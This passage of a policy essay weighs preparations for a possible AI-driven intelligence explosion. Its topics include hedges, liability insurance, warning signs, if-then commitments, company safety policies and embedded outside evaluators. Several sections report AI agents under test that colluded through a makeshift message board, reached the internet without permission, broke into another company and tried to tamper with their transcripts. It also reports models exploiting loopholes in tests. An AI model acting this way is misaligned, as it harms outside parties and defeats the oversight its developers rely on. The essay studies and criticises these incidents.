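Chan and colleagues organise their proposals by purpose: giving governments a view of automated AI research, steering or slowing an explosion, and preparing society for its effects. A web summary, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, makes some of them more concrete, for example by proposing a "speed limit" on the growth of AI capabilities. Sorting the proposals by scenario gives a different arrangement:

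| Measure | In the gradual scenario | In an abrupt transition | Cost if the abrupt transition never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated AI research, and auditors inside companies | Useful | Useful | Staff time and some risk of leaked secrets |
| Isolated computers for AI research agents | Useful | Useful | Slower research |
| Medical defences against engineered diseases | Useful | Useful | Little, since pandemics happen anyway |
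| Plans to pause particular research projects in data centres | Mostly idle | Useful | Salaries, drills and a risk of abuse |
| High speed limit on capabilities | Mostly idle | Useful if enforceable | Measurement and enforcement |
| Low speed limit on capabilities | Harmful | Useful if enforceable | Years of delayed benefits |
| Threats to stop a rival's AI research | Harmful | Could help or cause a war | A higher risk of war |

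Proposals for better information most clearly help in both scenarios. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems improve, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Economists need that spending breakdown to improve their estimates of *r*. Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what companies should report. METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can do at least part of this work.

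A planner can calculate the value of this information. The medium hedge in the earlier table loses 10 units in the gradual scenario and gains 40 in an abrupt one, so it breaks even when the probability of an abrupt scenario is 20%. Suppose a planner starts at 20% and expects a year of reporting to move the estimate to either 5% or 35%, with equal chances. At 5% the planner would skip the hedge, and at 35% the hedge would have an expected gain of 7.5 units. The reporting is therefore worth half of that, 3.75 units, provided the planner still has time to adopt the hedge.

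The proposals for steering an explosion vary much more in whether they help in both scenarios. Isolated computers are already useful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately, but they communicated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A company would want to prevent this even if AI never improved again.

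A speed limit could belong in more than one group, depending on where a government sets it. The best score on Epoch's general index has been rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. A limit of 10 points a year would slow ordinary progress immediately, while a limit of 100 would have almost no effect unless progress became abrupt. An if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure only once a stated sign appears, is attractive for the same reason as the higher limit.

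The speed is hard to measure. Estimates of Anthropic's recent pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so a regulator could hardly enforce a limit of twice the old pace. It could probably detect a tenfold acceleration, but by then much of the damage might be done.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such powers could delay useful progress and be abused. For example, a government could slow down every company except one it favoured. This would be bad in the gradual scenario and perhaps worse in an abrupt one, where even a short lead could become overwhelming. Plans to pause research therefore need some safeguards against abuse by the people who would carry them out.

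Threatening rivals is the most dangerous proposal, because if the gradual scenario is correct, a country could start a war to prevent a decisive lead that nobody was about to gain. Chan and colleagues ask countries only to clarify whether and how they would deter others from rapidly expanding automated research. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a fuller strategy of deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises that strategy for relying on threats of preventive war, and recommends mutual restraint and greater resilience instead. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller also warns against treating AI as a race that one country must win outright.

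Most of the proposals for preparing society are useful in both scenarios, but an abrupt transition makes starting early more important. AI might design vaccines as quickly as viruses, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. Factories and stockpiles therefore have to exist beforehand. Laws that stop officials from misusing AI also take years to establish, and they would be worth having even if AI stayed roughly as capable as it is now.

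The proposal to use AI in policymaking is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop safe ways of doing this so that governments can respond faster, but they also warn that automating important government functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. Using AI to analyse data for officials seems fairly safe. Giving it authority to act in an emergency could help during an abrupt transition, or could hand control to an untrustworthy system when that would be especially dangerous.

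Exercises are an inexpensive way to find such problems. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants dealt with severe economic disruption caused by advanced AI. The games explored what people would want to have ready before social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control came under threat. Such games can reveal a missing plan or an unclear chain of command, but they can't show that the participants' preferred remedies would work.

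### Who should prepare for what?

Nobody has to work on all of these measures. In July 2026 Toby Ord said that an intelligence explosion probably won't happen but is credible enough to prepare for. AI may be good at writing code without being able to choose the right experiments or invent new approaches, and then progress could level off. (Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI already predicts better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas will work.)

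Ord thinks even a temporary acceleration would be risky. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that AI capabilities could speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to respond. Compressing five years of progress into one could also skip the smaller accidents that normally lead people to regulate a technology.

His median date for AI that could transform the world is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century. He therefore rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects with quick results. The chance that AI arrives before a five-year project is finished might cut the project's expected value by 20%, perhaps by as much as 50%. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, its expected value is still five times as high after a 50% cut.

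The longer project needs to be only 1.25 times as good as the quick one to make up for a 20% loss in expected value, and twice as good to make up for a 50% loss. For someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive first and make the work useless, the longer project would need to be ten times as good. This arithmetic is sound, but the case for long projects depends largely on whether they really are 10 or 100 times better. Ord's examples include international treaties and careers that lead to senior government posts, for which there may be no quick substitute. But for many other projects, people are probably too optimistic about what five years of their work would achieve.

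Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to jointly cover every plausible date, while individuals specialise. Suppose a security engineer can do 10 units of work on containing AI agents or 2 on treaties, and a diplomat can do the reverse. If both divide their time equally, they produce 6 units of each kind of work. If they specialise, they produce 10 of each. The allocation formula can guide how the whole field divides its resources between scenarios, but each person need not split their time in the same proportions.

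He adds that people avoid long projects partly because they expect to feel foolish if AI makes their work obsolete halfway through. Feeling foolish wouldn't show that starting the project was the wrong choice. The mistake would be to treat one date as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

His portfolio also includes a moratorium on superintelligence, which would have serious downsides in the gradual scenario. He acknowledges that it could backfire by letting unused chips accumulate or by leaving many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. But his case for it doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He thinks nobody has established that building superintelligence would be safe or legitimate, which would be a reason to wait even if progress were slow.

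### Keeping options open

A government could also prepare for several strategies and choose between them later. RAND recommends this for the United States in its 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Clark also co-wrote the intelligence-explosion paper.

According to Clark, RAND considers seven strategies the United States might pursue. They include dominating AI development, developing it jointly with China, enforcing a global moratorium, and letting markets and competition make AI safer. The most desperate is building protected settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

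Which one makes sense depends on five things nobody knows:

- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to justify its benefits
- whether humans and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress AI programmes by controlling the technology

The best strategy depends on the circumstances. If danger is close, for example, buying time and building defences become more attractive. If countries can't agree to hold back, only coercion could restrain them. RAND therefore recommends spending now on things that several strategies would need, such as safety research, tools for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

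This reasoning resembles robust decision-making, which Field, Yohe and colleagues recommended for climate policy. Maximising expected value requires a probability for each future at the start. In robust decision-making, the planner tests each plan in many futures before settling their probabilities, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and changes it to cope with them. The planner aims for a plan that gives acceptable results in as many futures as possible.

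The two approaches can lead to different choices among the hedges in the earlier table. The light hedge yields 99 units in the gradual scenario and 20 in an abrupt transition, while the medium hedge yields 90 and 40. At a 10% probability of an abrupt transition, the light hedge has the higher expected value, 91.1 units to 85. But if a planner instead requires at least 80 units in the gradual scenario and 30 in an abrupt one, only the medium hedge qualifies, whatever the probability of an abrupt transition.

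If the probability of an abrupt transition is 10%, this planner gives up 6.1 units of expected value to avoid a very poor result in that scenario. Above about 31%, the medium hedge also has the higher expected value, so the two approaches lead to the same choice. The method may help people who can't agree on a probability, but they still have to agree on what result is acceptable. If they lower the requirement for an abrupt transition to 20 units, the light hedge also meets it.

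Keeping options open also costs money every year, so a precaution that seems cheap at first can become fairly expensive. Clark expects RAND's approach to be expensive, and compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. Suppose the ability to halt AI research costs 1 unit a year to maintain and would be worth 40 units in an abrupt transition. Ten years of readiness would cost 10 units, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of needing it in that decade were above 25%.

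Some options also conflict. If the United States visibly prepares to dominate AI, China has less reason to trust an offer of joint development. An agreement to slow down requires each country to give up some of its freedom to race ahead, so a government that refuses to give up any option can't make a believable promise. Research on verification is probably the best investment here, because it makes agreements possible without committing anyone to sign one. Ord gives a precedent from the Cold War. When the Americans and Soviets wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, they could saw the aircraft in half and leave the pieces where the other side's reconnaissance could see them.

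Other RAND researchers favour a narrower set of preparations. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) recommends starting with "no-regret steps". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, mainly by becoming more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Most of these preparations would be useful in both scenarios, but relying on them alone would leave the country with fewer ways to stop an intelligence explosion that resilience couldn't contain.

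### Letting insurers set the price

Robin Hanson thinks a sudden leap by one AI system is unlikely, but in *Foom Liability* (2023) he proposed a hedge that doesn't require governments to agree on the probability. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively.) He would make AI companies pay heavily for accidents that resemble the early stages of such a disaster. He wrote that he prefers policies with large benefits if the risk is high and low costs if it is low.

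Hanson expects many near misses for every extreme case. For example, an AI might try to escape its owners' control and fail, or succeed but be too weak to cause a catastrophe. If companies have to pay more the closer an accident comes to disaster, they will take more care to prevent the disaster too. He would hold them liable even if they had been careful, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. They would also need insurance to prove that they could pay.

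The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could perform a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
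- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M is $100 million, F is 2, and an accident does $10 million of harm. The company owes $110 million if none of the conditions applies, $880 million if three apply, and about $28 billion if all eight do. An insurer that puts the yearly chance of the largest claim at one in 1,000 would charge at least $28 million a year to cover it, while one that puts it at one in 100,000 could charge about $280,000. Companies that most people consider safe would therefore pay little, and legislatures would not have to decide who is right about the risk.

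Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson about almost everything else here, said he could see the scheme helping if every country enforced it. The attack on Hugging Face also partly supports Hanson's expectation of near misses. The agents acted on their own, took private information from another company and tried to tamper with the record. A court might find that these actions met three of Hanson's conditions.

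The scheme would work less well in an abrupt transition, the scenario Hanson designed it for, than in a gradual one. In a gradual transition, insurers could learn from each accident and adjust their prices. An abrupt transition might produce few near misses, or none early enough to help. Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so the incentive depends entirely on smaller accidents happening first. Until they do, insurers have to guess the risk much as everyone else does.

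An insurer also can't lose more than it has, so a company with $10 billion has little reason to charge for the rest of a $28 billion claim. Regulators could require more capital, but then fewer insurers would offer cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers already withdrawing from AI risks. If nobody sells the required insurance, the requirement becomes a ban. *foom liability*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, initially treats his proposal as a ban but later favours requiring the most ambitious companies to insure against $10–100 billion of damage.

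Insurance wouldn't necessarily make companies safer. In a LawAI blog post, a writer who works for an AI insurance start-up asks whether outside checks could turn into box-ticking and whether insurers might simply use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers from claims. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes a related change to the law that would let people sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Courts would still have to decide how close an accident came to catastrophe.

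A state-run scheme could avoid the shortage of private insurers. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay a risk-based fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips. But Chan and colleagues note that companies may be able to keep improving an existing model without training a new one from scratch, so a software-driven explosion might need few of the large runs that trigger the fee.

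Heavy liability could also discourage the reporting that Chan and colleagues want. A company that might owe $880 million for an accident has a strong reason to hide it, especially if it happened inside the company's laboratory and outsiders never noticed. Auditors inside the company would make accidents harder to hide. A government could also charge much less for accidents that companies report promptly, although that would weaken the incentive to prevent them.

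## Can preparation wait for warning signs?

A planner could wait until an abrupt transition looks closer and prepare then, instead of spending on precautions every year. People board up their windows only when a hurricane is forecast, because the warning usually comes a few days ahead and the work takes an afternoon. Whether waiting works for AI depends on how much warning there will be and how long the preparations take.

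The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce under Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, a serious danger may arrive before society is protected. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't settle which mistake is worse.

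### What waiting would gain

Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, compared the debate about existential risk from AI to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Engineers in 1920 had no turbojet to test, and any safety rules they wrote for one would probably have been useless. Holden Karnofsky favours early preparation but accepts part of this argument. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he warned that many current tests and safeguards could look "ill-conceived" after another year or two. He was at least partly right about the tests. The *International AI Safety Report* found that, by early 2026, AI models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

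Waiting also leaves more of the work to people with better tools and more money. Ord guesses that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done early, which favors waiting as long as there is time to do it later.

An abrupt transition might not give any warning signs. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the article that quotes LeCun, counters that technology can advance suddenly. It argues that rules have to exist beforehand because another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might put AGI within a few months' training. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper that *Science* published in 2024, argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. They note that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change. But they give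 no calculation, and the claim can't be true of every precaution at every probability of harm.

### How reliable must the warning be?

Let *p* be the chance of an abrupt transition, *L* the loss that preparation would avoid, *c* the cost of preparing, and *q* the chance that a warning comes early enough to prepare. Assume for now that there are no false alarms and that preparation works equally well whenever it starts.

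Someone who acts now pays *c* whatever happens. Someone who waits pays *c* only if the transition is coming and the warning arrives in time, which has probability *pq*. If the transition comes without enough warning, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), they lose *L*. Acting now is therefore better when:

*pL*(1 − *q*) > *c*(1 − *pq*)

The left side is the expected loss from missing the warning, and the right side is the expected saving from preparing only if a warning comes. In an invented example, *p* is 10%, *L* is 100 and *c* is 3. If *q* is 50%, the left side is 5 and the right side is 2.85, so the planner should act now. If *q* is 90%, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.73, so the planner should wait. The decision changes when *q* is about 72%.

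With the same cost and loss, people who disagree about the probability need very different amounts of confidence in the warning:

| Chance of an abrupt transition | Waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 97% |

At 3% or below, preparing before a warning is never worthwhile. At 50%, waiting for a warning makes sense only for someone almost certain to get one.

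False alarms make waiting less attractive, because the planner spends resources responding to them too. If there is a one-in-five chance of a false alarm when no transition is coming, the 72% in the example rises to 78%.

The case for waiting is much stronger if early preparation might not work. Suppose measures designed today would prevent only half the loss, while measures designed after a warning would prevent all of it. With *p* at 10%, acting now has an expected cost of 8: 3 for the measures and 5 for the losses they fail to prevent. Waiting has an expected cost of about 5.2, even if a timely warning is only 50% likely. Acting now would be justified only if today's measures prevented at least 79% of the loss.

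One reply is that planners can introduce imperfect measures now and fix them later. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests managing AI risk the way companies develop AI products, by releasing early versions and improving them. This seems right for a company's testing procedures, but it is riskier for a law that takes years to amend.

The chance of a timely warning, *q*, is the chance that a sign appears, someone who can respond notices it, and they finish responding before the transition. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, *q* is only about 51%.

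### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Some preparations take far longer than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider which problems people can leave to later, more capable AI systems. Their examples of problems that can mostly wait are nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, both of which they expect to come late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these areas now.

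Some problems will arise before AI is good enough to solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. Nobody could then ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since an AI-driven takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power.

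The best chance to deal with other problems may come well before they arise. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could influence how large their drone armies eventually become. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up the negotiations much. Whoever holds office when the transition begins will probably still hold it during the most important months. Machine-learning researchers can put pressure on AI companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

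Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The guarantee is better only if a country values the first fifth at more than a fifth of the whole, as most governments probably would. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

So a planner needs a separate *q* for each preparation. A year's warning might be enough to move AI agents onto isolated computers but almost useless for negotiating a treaty. That is a reason to start slow preparations now and leave some quick ones until later.

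Early work can also make a later response faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that civil servants in sensitive areas of the American and British governments can't easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. If governments change their procurement and security rules now, officials might get AI help months sooner in an emergency.

### Deciding in advance what to do

An if-then commitment is a decision made now to take an expensive measure later if a specified condition is met. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

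His main example is an AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The "if" part, or tripwire, is that the AI's advice would give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. The "then" part requires the developer to release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and to store it securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release or even keep the model until it can, which probably means pausing development as the tripwire gets close.

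People can agree to this without agreeing on a forecast. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon will expect to need the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to do little more than run the tests until then. Bengio and colleagues want governments to do something similar, with strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. They see company commitments as a stopgap until such rules exist.

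Deciding in advance what to do saves time arguing about it later. But people still need time to carry out the plan, and a test only shows what a model could do on the day of the test. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory when a model gets close to the tripwire.

How large should the buffer be? Suppose AI capability rises by one unit a month, a company tests its models every three months, and the safeguards take six months to build. A model could be just below the buffer at one test, gain three units before the next, and gain six more while the company builds the safeguards. The buffer has to be at least nine units:

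| Pace of progress | Buffer needed if development continues | Buffer needed if development stops at the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a month | 9 units | 3 units |
| 3 units a month | 27 units | 9 units |
| 10 units a month | 90 units | 30 units |

A company with a ten-unit buffer would be safe at the original pace. At three times that pace, in the worst case, the test would come ten days before the model reached the tripwire. At ten times the pace, the model could pass through the whole buffer between two tests. A strict discontinuity of 100 units would cross every buffer in the table.

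Pausing at the warning sign cuts the necessary buffer by two-thirds, so an if-then commitment depends heavily on the promise to pause. Without that promise, a company that wants to be ready for very fast progress needs such a large buffer that it would have to build the safeguards almost immediately, and the commitment would hardly differ from acting now.

Even these buffers depend on accurate tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes show that an AI has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it doesn't. A model that fails at a dangerous task in testing may succeed in a slightly different setting or after a little more training, so they call for large safety margins. A critic replying to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* makes the objection more bluntly, asking whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop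 when you get there".

### What companies did with their promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the first sets of if-then commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original September 2023 version matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

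Anthropic weakened some of these commitments before it faced any abrupt transition. It had promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under third-level protections without publishing those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version of its policy was outdated, and that the current version did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level.

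Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

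*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Karnofsky had recommended such "escape clauses". The argument for them is reasonable, but they are most likely to apply when several companies are racing, which is also when an abrupt transition seems most likely. Outsiders can't base their plans on a promise that may be withdrawn under those conditions.

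The new policy relies more on published safety plans, risk reports and outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July. Some revisions added checks, such as the April change that let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request external reviews of risk reports. Frequent revision is desirable in a new framework that is still improving, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a company changed a rule because it had learned something or because the rule had become inconvenient.

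*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if models appeared to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have since done everything on its list, or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. This is a useful check on shifting standards, but a little unfair, because someone in 2020 might have chosen a sign that later research showed to be less dangerous than it sounded. Companies could make it easier to tell lowered standards from justified changes by writing down, along with each tripwire, what evidence would justify moving it.

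OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after their AI agents had acted outside their limits. This shows that companies can stop for a while despite competition, and that clear signs of trouble sometimes lead to action. But the pauses came only after something had gone wrong, and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to resume. In an abrupt transition, the first incident serious enough to make a company stop might be too severe to recover from.

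The incidents that became public may be a small part of the total. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is roughly right, warning signs are not especially rare, and the harder part is getting them to people who can act.

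### Who would see the signs?

The clearest sign of an approaching intelligence explosion would be AI taking over AI research, which happens inside companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that each step will look modest, so people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest agreeing beforehand on a trigger, such as AI having automated 50% of machine-learning researchers' work.

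That figure is hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, but leading work under supervision is different from replacing labour, so the estimate doesn't mean the company was halfway to the trigger. Two companies could report very different percentages for the same amount of automation, depending on how they defined it. Companies and regulators would have to agree on a definition before anyone got close to 50%, because a company near the threshold would have a strong interest in which definition was chosen.

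METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic shows that outsiders can measure something useful, but it took 11 weeks. If progress became ten times faster, about two years' worth of progress at the old pace would happen in that time. A study like this would have to run continuously to serve as an alarm.

Tests just before a model's release would also miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside investigators had six days on site at OpenAI after that incident. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator described the agents' work as often wrong,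 overconfident or missing key details. Investigators would have even more to read during an abrupt transition.

In September 2026 both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is further along. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish.

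OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly its monitoring | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months, with restrictions on using what staff say |
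| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but says they fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements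 over time.

All four assessments concern how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards work. None, as described, would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. An assessor might therefore catch a model deceiving its developers but miss an abrupt transition in which two years of progress took place in three months.

Embedded evaluations may also achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns. The terms announced so far mostly cover access and publication, so the companies still decide whether to stop development.

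In the earlier example, waiting made sense only if a timely warning was at least 72% likely. A warning may be that likely to come in time for a measure a company can take within days, using evaluators who already work there. Nothing in the 2026 record supports a figure that high for treaties, new institutions or vaccine factories, which take years.
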